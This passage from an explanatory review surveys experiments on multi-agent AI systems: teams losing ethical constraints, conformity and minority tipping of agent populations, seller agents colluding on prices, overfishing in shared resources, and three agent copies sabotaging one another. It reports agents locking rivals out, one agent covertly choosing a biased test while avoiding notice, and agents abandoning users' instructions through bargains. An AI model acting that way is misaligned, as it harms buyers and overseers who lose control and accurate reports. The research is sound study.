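The AI graders might also have been rewarding cautious language. To check, the researchers paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether one agent or a team had written them. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, regardless of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the individual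 ratings are rough. But the gap between single agents and teams is too large to attribute to the AI graders rewarding cautious language.

### How a team loses a constraint

Transcripts of the teams' work suggest two causes, the first of which is the division of labour. A manager receives the whole request, splits it into smaller jobs and writes instructions for each. Each agent works from its own instructions, so a constraint the manager leaves out tends to be lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering them. A single agent working from the whole request considered the ethics explicitly.

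In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program should minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote the code that ranked articles by 0.7 × *m* + 0.3 × *c*, highest first, where *m* is how likely the article is to be misinformation and *c* is the program's confidence. If *c* is 0.8, an article with an *m* of 0.9 scores 0.87, and one with an *m* of 0.1 scores 0.31. The program therefore promoted the articles it was supposed to hold back, and misinformation made up 88% of its recommendations, which attracted 4.1 million views. A single agent on the same task wrote a formula that cut an article's score by up to 70% if the article looked false. Misinformation made up 20% of its recommendations, which attracted 2.7 million views.

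The second cause is that agents ignore objections. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues busy with their own tasks ignored the emails and later stopped writing to the senders. The communications director therefore heard mainly from agents willing to go ahead. If an agent working alone refuses, there is no proposal, but a team can still produce one without the member that refuses. Agents that did respond to a doubtful idea often added caveats instead of rejecting it.

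The reviewers in the software team deferred to other agents, generally running the existing tests and approving the work. For example, one agent devised a strategy that would maximise misinformation and asked the agent responsible for ranking to approve it. The ranking agent did so without mentioning that the strategy differed from the more balanced method it had written itself.

The researchers also tested 90 consultancies, which had between 3 and 16 agents and varied in their roles and in who could email whom. Only the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had much effect on the scores. This is slightly at odds with the first cause, since one might expect a consultancy of specialists to lose more constraints than one with a mixture of roles. But all 90 divided the work in some way, so the comparison does not show what would happen without any division.

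### Whether a better model closes the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with a newer model, Opus 4.5, and used a regression to separate two possible effects. The newer model might improve single agents and teams equally, which would leave the gap as it was, or it might improve teams more. The regression estimates three numbers:

- β₁ is the difference between a team and a single agent when both use Opus 4.1.
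- β₂ is the change in a single agent's score when it switches to Opus 4.5.
- β₃ is the interaction effect, meaning the extra change when a team switches.

The gap with Opus 4.5 is therefore β₁ + β₃. If β₃ is zero, the gap stays the same, and if β₃ cancels β₁, it disappears. These are the results for ethics, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Single agent's change (β₂) | Interaction (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
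|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap between the single agent and the team nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task but did not change in the news task. Shen and colleagues conclude that the newer model reduced the harm from working in a team in the first two settings.

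Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.5 is more cautious everywhere. In the sepsis task, single agents already scored close to the maximum, so a more cautious model could hardly improve their scores and its caution would show up mostly in the teams. In the news task, where single agents had more room to improve, single agents and teams improved by the same amount. Where the gap closed, the teams also lost most of their business advantage. In the consultancy, for example, it fell from 0.550 to 0.062. So the newer teams made roughly the same trade-offs as a single agent, rather than combining the old teams' effectiveness with better ethics.

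Later models do not continue the improvement. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on new versions of the two software tasks, using five Claude models. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model with a small gap on one task will have a small gap on another.

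### Models that show no gap

Shen and colleagues found little or no gap between single agents and teams with two of OpenAI's models. Single agents running on GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, so a team's score had little room to fall. Teams running on GPT-5-mini had trouble working together and often failed to send their emails in the right format. Claude's constitution is not the standard OpenAI set for its models, so the researchers graded the GPT models again using OpenAI's published Model Spec. They found differences in only some of the tasks, including a 1.4-point difference on the bank's request.

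These results limit how general the claim can be. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the pattern "across all settings". The current version replaces "are" with "can be" in its title and claims only that in some realistic cases a single agent follows its specification and a team built from the same model does not. Such cases are enough to show that testing a model alone does not establish that a team of its copies is safe, but they do not show how often teams are worse, because the researchers chose tasks in which business and ethics conflict. The gap can also be large only if the single agent behaves fairly well.

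A smaller simulation also suggests that the effect depends on the details of the scenario. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes five agents running a service company after an outage at an important customer. Each agent summarised the problem in terms of its own job, and each summary left out a little more of the cause. The company's records came to show, wrongly, that the clock for compensating the customer had stopped, and the agents did not correct this even after receiving decisive evidence. A single agent given the same scenario kept the records accurate. But the team also behaved well in several earlier versions, such as those where the evidence was plain from the start or all the agents shared one document.

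### Making one agent responsible

Srinivasan and colleagues then asked why the teams in their experiments did worse and what would help. Their version of the sepsis task had two targets: catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else were discharged. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, enough to catch at most half the cases. The agents therefore had to favour one target, and the teams favoured the budget more often than single agents did.

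The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to the others to act, as bystanders sometimes do in emergencies. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent in each run had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Each of these steps was less likely in the teams the researchers examined most closely than in runs with a single agent.

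Single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams, averaged over the five models. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in all three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, they accounted for only 16%. Even the higher figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it recorded, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

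The researchers' changes to the teams are better evidence, since they assigned these at random. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective changes were making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and having the project manager write a safety document for everyone. Together, these brought teams close to or above the level of a single agent in almost every case. The main exception was Opus 4.6 in the news task, where the team remained 8 points behind.

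### Facts that only one agent knows

A team can also fail when there is no conflict between profit and ethics. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the members of a group must combine what they know to find the best option. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, for example, three judges choose between two job applicants. Applicant A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and applicant B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All the judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. Every judge therefore sees more weaknesses than strengths in A, and the reverse in B. They will choose B unless they share what each of them alone knows.

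*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 studies in which human groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when only some members knew certain facts than when everyone knew all of them.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which chose between two options in decisions like hiring or buying property. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, and each model was tested 400 times. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other Claude models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the right option would get at least three votes about 31% of the time, so discussion helped most of these groups little or not at all.

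Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, looked for where the process breaks down. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, most of them well behind today's best. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. On a smaller set of tasks, groups running on GPT-4.1 were right only 3.7% of the time. This rose to 92.6% when the researchers made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. The agents could clearly reason from the facts once they had them, but they had been settling on the option their shared facts favoured before the other facts came out.

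Telling the agents to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from about 23% to 47%. Li and colleagues got a much larger improvement by making the agents follow a short procedure. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 groups were right 80% of the time on the tasks where they had previously been right 3.7% of the time.

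### Alignment or competence

The hidden-profile failures look mostly like failures of competence. No agent in these groups gains from a wrong answer, and nothing suggests that any agent wants one. Anthropic found that accuracy rose with the models' general intelligence, which also points to competence. But it attributes failures like these to a missing disposition, because every model it tested understood in the abstract that a consensus is not necessarily evidence, but did not act on this without prompting. A missing disposition could be a matter of alignment, for example if agents keep quiet because training taught them to be agreeable, but the experiments do not show why they keep quiet.

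Shen and colleagues' results are harder to classify as failures of competence or of alignment. When two goals conflict, a team that forgets one of them will usually do better on the other, so the teams' better business results don't show that they were competent but misaligned. The agents whose ranking code contradicted their own documentation probably made a mistake that happened to bring in more views.

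Lack of ability explains the consultancy's behavior less well. One agent read a colleague's objection and then stopped writing to that colleague, so it knew about the problem. The team that planned paperwork to defend its lending strategy also knew. Since a single agent running on the same model refused that request, this looks like induced misalignment.

If nobody in a team noticed the harm, the failure may be one of competence or of how the team divided the work. Misalignment is a more likely explanation if someone noticed and did nothing. In the sepsis task, the single agents' lead fell from 24 points to 17 when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program and noticed the harm, and to 4 when they also accounted for whether anyone had tried to fix it. Failing to act thus seems to have mattered more than failing to notice, although the two are hard to separate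 because an agent can fix only harm it has noticed.

A coder that finds a fault in someone else's part of the program and leaves it alone is keeping to its assignment, which is often what people want from an AI agent. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents that exceed their assignments whenever they see fit could cause harm of their own. Reporting the fault to the project manager seems safer, but requiring coders to do so did not reliably close the gap either. The researchers changed only the agents' instructions and organisation, so training might produce agents that are better at raising such problems, or managers that are better at acting on them.

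## Experiments on opinions and conventions in populations of agents

A team of agents has roles, a task and usually a manager, any of which may explain a bad result. Other experiments remove all three and leave only agents that see each other's choices before making their own. These experiments test whether following others is enough to lead a group to choices its members would not have made alone.

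### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues simulated populations of 50 agents, using one of nine models for all the agents in each population. Each agent supported one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and saw neither its own earlier opinion nor anyone's reasons. The researchers tested 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

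One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of them started in favour of biological sex classification, some runs moved towards each position, and when 90% did, nearly every run stayed with biological sex classification. But on renewable energy and fossil fuels, populations of the same model always came to favour renewables, whatever the starting split.

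A single rule fitted the choices of almost every model on almost every pair:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

Here *m* is the current balance of opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to 1 if everyone supports the first. *P*(*m*) is the probability that an agent shown this balance picks the first opinion. The parameter β is the strength of the majority's pull, and *h* is the model's own bias, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same rule for magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an external magnetic field.

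Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. The table shows how an agent responds to different levels of support for the opinion it favours.

| Current support for the favoured opinion | Chance that an agent picks it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 0% | 4% |

Support for the favoured opinion tends to grow when the chance in the second column is higher than the current share of supporters, and to shrink when it is lower. The dividing line is at about 28% support. From an even split, support grows until about 99% of agents hold the favoured opinion. From 20%, it shrinks to about 6%, because the majority on the other side outweighs the agents' lean. A population that starts near the opposite consensus therefore stays there, with about 94% of agents holding the opinion they lean against.

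### When a population stays stuck

The balance of opinion stays the same on average when *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). Suppose the lean is positive but the population is stuck at a negative balance, −*M*. Rearranging the equation gives the lean at which the population would stay exactly there:

*h* = *M* − artanh(*M*)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, the second term is at least as large as the first for every *M*, so a population with a positive lean cannot get stuck. If β is above 1, the right-hand side first rises with *M* and then falls. Its peak, at *M* = √(1 − 1/β), gives the strongest lean that conformity can hold down. A population can therefore stay stuck only if β is above 1 and

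|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

When β is 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27, so a population with a lean of 0.2 can get stuck. When shown an even split, an agent with a lean of 0.2 would pick its favoured opinion about 69% of the time, compared with about 74% for an agent at the limit. A fairly small change in a model's preferences can therefore decide whether a population recovers. The calculation assumes a large population, and in a small one a run of chance choices may eventually get the population unstuck.

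De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and *h* for each model and pair. More than 60% of the pairs were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemini's reasoning was switched off and GPT-5 mini's was at its lowest setting, so the figures may not hold for models that think before they answer. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved some pairs across the limit. But the formula predicted well which populations would stay stuck. The researchers chose 20 pairs for each model and started populations with 95% of agents against the model's lean. Populations whose pair was within the limit generally stayed against the lean, while the others recovered.

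### Tipping a population

An attack could leave a population stuck on an opinion. To test this, the researchers added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 fixed agents moved a population of 50 Gemma agents away from the opinion it leaned towards, and the population did not move back after they were removed. On renewable energy, the population returned to its original view once the fixed agents were removed, even when there were 225 of them.

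The fixed agents work by making their side look larger on the list the others see. In the imaginary population with β at 2 and *h* at 0.2, the researchers' equations imply that it would take 20 fixed agents to turn the other 50 against their lean. Once those 20 had left, three fixed agents on the favoured side would be enough to turn the population back, so an operator who noticed the problem could correct it with far fewer agents than the attacker had used.

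The paper warns that small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a population, but the 35 in its main example made up 41% of all the agents. It also reports that fewer than 10% are enough in some cases. According to its equations, however, a minority that small can turn a population against the opinion it favours only if that preference is very weak. When shown an even split of opinions, the agents would have to pick the favoured one less than about 56% of the time.

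### What conformity says about alignment

De Marzo and colleagues call their agents individually aligned only in the sense that the agents follow the model's default leaning, which may not be a good one. On the political questions, many people would prefer that an AI model take no side.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests that agents often do not abandon correct answers as easily, which makes the result less worrying. Models that could reliably solve a set of tasks alone went along with a wrong group 10.4% of the time. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people judging the length of lines did so 32% of the time. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. An agent given only a list of opinions may follow the majority partly because it has no better evidence.

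It is also unclear whether better models conform more. In the three model families that De Marzo and colleagues could compare, the larger model tended to follow the majority more closely, but the difference was large in only one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study of eleven models by Weng and colleagues in which larger models were more independent. That study gave the models correct and then incorrect guidance, so they had a right answer to defend, which may explain why the results conflict.

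Populations can recover, at least partly, from an attack. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that average behaviour moved back towards its earlier level after they removed or replaced the committed agents.

The tendency to follow the majority is a disposition of a single model. A researcher can measure it by showing one agent an invented list of opinions, and De Marzo and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such a list to manipulate an agent when no other agents are present. So their result shows that tests without any information about other agents will miss this failure, not that all tests of single models must miss it. The failure fits the definition of induced misalignment better than that of system-level misalignment, assuming that the model's lean is the right target. The developer could train the model to rely less on majorities,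 or the operator could stop showing agents the count.

### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, agents have a reason to agree but no reason to prefer one option to another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes the game played in populations of 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter of the alphabet as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. The agents still settled on one name, usually within 15 rounds, where a round is one interaction per agent.

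When the only names were Q and M, populations did not settle on them equally often, even though agents with no memory chose between them almost evenly.

| Model | First choices for M | Runs won by M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

The result for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Chance cannot plausibly explain the results for the other three models.

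Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to their histories. An agent running on Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a name that had matched its partner's, and almost always switched to its partner's name after a failure. In these cases it treated the letters alike, but after two failures it favored M. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M next 55% of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, an agent with the opposite history, M against Q and then Q against M, would have chosen Q 55% of the time, but it chose M 85% of the time.

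Across the likely histories, agents chose M about 56% of the time in their third interaction. More pairs then matched on M, so those agents repeated it and exposed others to it, until every agent used it. The bias therefore appeared only after an agent's first choice, and the group magnified it. A developer could find the bias by giving single agents artificial histories, as the researchers did, but would have to know which histories to try.

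### Committed minorities

The researchers then took populations that had already agreed on a name and made some agents always use the other name. The table gives the smallest number of these agents that made the rest switch.

| Model | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
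| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

For three of the models, the name that tended to win was also harder to overturn. Similarly, the imaginary population of 50 needed 20 fixed agents to turn it against its lean but only three to turn it back. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents, while overturning M among Llama 2 agents took a committed majority of two-thirds. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

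These numbers depend on the experiment's design. An agent that remembers only five interactions gives no extra weight to a convention that has lasted for months, so real conventions might be more stable. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions in this test, which may have made them easier to convert than the others. Calling something Q instead of M is also harmless, so the experiment shows how a minority could change a group's conventions, but not that it could change the group's values.

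Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may only have been repeating text from their training data. When they described the game to a range of models, most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy, and many predicted that the players would end up agreeing. Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked answered that it was playing with a single partner. If agents had stuck to the first name that worked with one partner, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed on one.

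The objection makes the agents' agreement less surprising, because they may have known what such games reward. It explains the collective bias much less well, since nothing in the research on these games implies that M should beat Q, and it does not easily explain why agents abandoned a name that everyone was using.

### Group size

The same research group later used words with social meaning. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models responded to every possible memory, then used the responses to simulate populations of many sizes. Groups sometimes strengthened agents' initial preference and sometimes reversed it. When agents chose between "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial preferences, but populations of agents running two of the models settled on "her", while those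 running the other two settled on "his".

Testing a small group may not reveal what a larger one will do. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but only groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In a small group, a word that gets ahead early by luck can quickly take over. This luck averages out in large groups, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

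### Order and network

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other, but agents in a workplace often act in a fixed order, and each sees only what came before. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications in turn. The agents ran on the same model but played different roles: a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written about it, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 orders.

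With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the share of applications approved ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending on the order. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%. The order changed the number of approvals by up to about 3,400 with the small model and 1,250 with the large one, although the roles, instructions and applicants stayed the same.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact, not on the model's size or alignment. Their results contradict the claim about size, since the larger model cut the range from 59 percentage points to about 22. Size also mattered when four agents judged each application separately and a fifth combined their verdicts. In that setup, the small model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. The large model approved about 82% and still favoured applicants with better credit.

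Changing the order also changes who makes the final decision. A bank with human staff would also expect different results if its consumer advocate made that decision instead of its risk manager. The researchers consider who goes first more important, because approval was lowest when the risk manager did. Comparing only the six orders that end with a given role would show how much of the effect comes from the earlier discussion.

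*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depends on which agents meet each other. But its agents follow simple programmed rules, and it warns that simulations with language models are still unreliable.

The network may matter less when agents run on language models. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view. He then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules. Network connectivity explained almost none of the difference between the populations' final states. The wording of the messages and each model's tendency to drift in one direction mattered much more.

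Drift can dominate because it accumulates. If each round of exchanges raised average confidence by one percentage point, a population that began at 50% would reach certainty after 50 rounds, however its members were connected. Populations of four of the eight models became confident of false claims this way. In standard models of opinion, by contrast, agents average their neighbours' views, so a group can never become more confident than its most confident member was at the start.

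These results are compatible with a large effect of speaking order in the loan experiment, where each agent spoke only once and one of them decided. Dhayalkar's agents kept revising their views, so a model's drift had time to outweigh the influence of particular neighbours. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) also found that, across 22 models tested on the same network under identical conditions, the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from almost none to almost all. Its explanation is that the network limits which outcomes a population can reach, while the model affects which of them occurs.

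## Experiments with markets, shared resources and conflicting instructions

The agents in the opinion and naming experiments could not gain from each other's losses, but sellers in a market often can, as can agents that share a limited resource or have conflicting instructions. Experiments with such agents show how much a bad result depends on each agent's goals and how much it depends on the other agents' actions.

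### Price floors among sellers

Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

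An example shows why such an agreement can last. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item, and each round 24 buyers will pay up to 20 for one item. If every seller charges 20, each sells eight items and earns 80 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all 24 buyers and earns 216 that round, but if its rivals respond by selling at cost, it earns nothing after that. Keeping to the agreement for three rounds earns 240, so a seller that expects it to last that long does better by not undercutting. With eight sellers, each earns only 30 a round, and the agreement has to last eight rounds before keeping to it earns more than undercutting.

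Matching prices do not prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if competition drove them all down to the wholesale price. Anthropic does not give the important figure, which is how far above the wholesale price the sellers settled.

Economists had already found collusion among much simpler programs. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that sellers that learned by trial and error came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models may avoid both problems. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that sellers running on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level,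 partly to avoid price wars. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices divided the market between them.

Fish and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions greatly affected how far prices rose. A shop owner's wording could therefore raise prices across a whole market without the owner intending it or knowing why.

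### Profit as an alignment target

An agent told to maximise profit is following its instruction when it agrees to a price floor with competitors. But most principals want more than their instruction literally says. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and the owner of the business would pay the fine. The agent is misaligned if the alignment target is what a law-abiding owner would want, or if it is a specification that tells the agent to avoid harming others.

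It is harder to find fault with agents that match prices on a public board. In the United States, sellers may generally follow each other's published prices as long as they have not agreed to do so, and human shopkeepers often do. Each price might satisfy the agent's owner and a regulator, but buyers still pay more. This is a system-level failure if the target includes the buyers' interests, but there is no failure if it covers only the sellers' principals, who all gain.

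Collusion is nevertheless easier to break than the deadlock in the job queue, where one considerate agent made almost no difference. A single seller that always priced just above cost would win every buyer, and the others would have to lower their prices too. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a structural risk remains even if one participant is replaced. Price-fixing of this kind is therefore not purely structural, because it requires every seller to go along with it. Sellers are more likely to do so when they all run on one model, and Anthropic suggests that similarity between agents can make competition disappear.

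### Fishing from a shared lake

Restraint by all the sellers in a market harms the buyers, but when agents share a resource that can run out, everyone needs restraint. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation with three such resources, one of them a stock of fish. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each run as having five agents, all copies of the same model. The agents aim to harvest as much as they can, but the resource has to survive.

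Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to a limit of 100. If five agents take 10 tonnes each, they leave 50, and the lake is full again a month later. If they take 12 each, they leave 40, which grows to 80. The next month they take another 60, leaving 20, which grows to 40. In the third month there are not enough fish for everyone to take 12, and the lake is soon empty.

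If one agent takes 12 tonnes while the others take 10, it gains 2 tonnes and the lake recovers to only 96. If everyone then takes a tenth of the stock each month, the lake stays at 96 and each agent gets 9.6 tonnes instead of 10. After five months the greedy agent has lost everything it gained, and if fishing continues beyond that, it ends up worse off by its own standard. An agent that overfishes here may be failing to look ahead. But if it expects the others to empty the lake anyway, it has little reason to hold back.

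Only the largest and most powerful models tested in *Cooperate or Collapse* ever kept the resource going, and even the best of them did so less than 54% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about today's best models. *Cooperate or Collapse* also tested one possible cause of the failures, that agents could not predict the long-term consequences of their harvests, by adding a sentence to the instructions stating how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. Agents with this information did better. Since the sentence gave them no new goal or penalty, the improvement suggests that they had failed partly through a lack of competence.

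The agents' success also depended on communication. The agents in Anthropic's market agreed on prices through a private channel, and the agents in GovSim agreed in conversation on how much to fish. In both cases, every agent gave up a quick gain so that the whole group would earn more later. The same ability to coordinate looks like cooperation in GovSim and collusion in the market because the market has buyers, who were not part of the conversation.

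### Sharing a codebase

Newer models have also shared a resource by dividing it up. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in a shared codebase over 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned their own work. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus agents proposed 980, and both groups completed few of them.

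Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because each kept to its own files and they hardly worked together. Of the models Anthropic compared, only Sonnet 5 produced agents that both shared files and completed most of their changes. Telling agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. Separate files solve the problem for code, but agents fishing a lake would still need a rule about the total catch, because fish move around the lake.

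### Rules and sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should design such rules deliberately. They note that agents already share codebases, databases and computing power, and that even aligned agents can ruin a shared resource. Human societies have handled this problem with norms, laws and penalties, some meant for the common good and some used to coerce people. Because people bear the consequences of what AI systems do, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want people to have a say in the values built into agents' institutions, even if AI systems become able to design and run those institutions.

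This is a position rather than an experimental result, though *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* gives it some support. It reports that agents sharing resources drifted into collusion-like behaviour without being instructed to, and that existing safeguards on individual agents could not prevent this alone. Researchers have also begun to test particular institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites studies of elected leaders, reputation and sanctions among language-model agents.

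Whether a penalty works depends on why agents take too much. In the lake example, an agent gains 2 tonnes by overfishing once. A fine of just over 2 tonnes would remove the incentive if the operator caught every offence. If the operator catches only one offence in four, the fine has to be more than 8 tonnes. But an agent that overfishes because it cannot foresee the collapse needs information more than a threat, and telling it the limit takes less effort than policing it.

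Rules that make agents better at cooperating could also make them better at colluding. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a difficult balance between getting agents to cooperate and preventing both collusion and conflict. For example, a forum where agents agree on how to share a queue could also let them agree on prices if they were in a market. The forum's designers would have to decide which agreements to allow, and to do that they would need to know who else each agreement affects.

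### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in different languages. Only one copy could succeed, so they could not agree to share. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, gave the agents four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. The models differed in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution, as passivity if all but one gave up, and as force if one shut the others out. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not.

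The three instructions contradicted each other, so no model could have satisfied them all. People could have prevented this by comparing their instructions beforehand, or by giving each agent its own copy of the program. But the agents were responsible for the sabotage, since any of them could have stopped and asked a human what to do. Every model faced the same contradiction, so the difference between Mythos 5 and the older models must come from the models or from how they respond to this kind of conflict. Anthropic says the older models behaved as they did because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

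The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Like the other models, it sabotaged its rivals at first, and in some runs one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and may resort to force sooner.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one of these, the agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. A contest is better than sabotage, but the agents settled a question that their principals should have decided. Giving up a task because of a bargain the principal has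 never heard of is hard to reconcile with an agent's alignment target.

### The same choice many times

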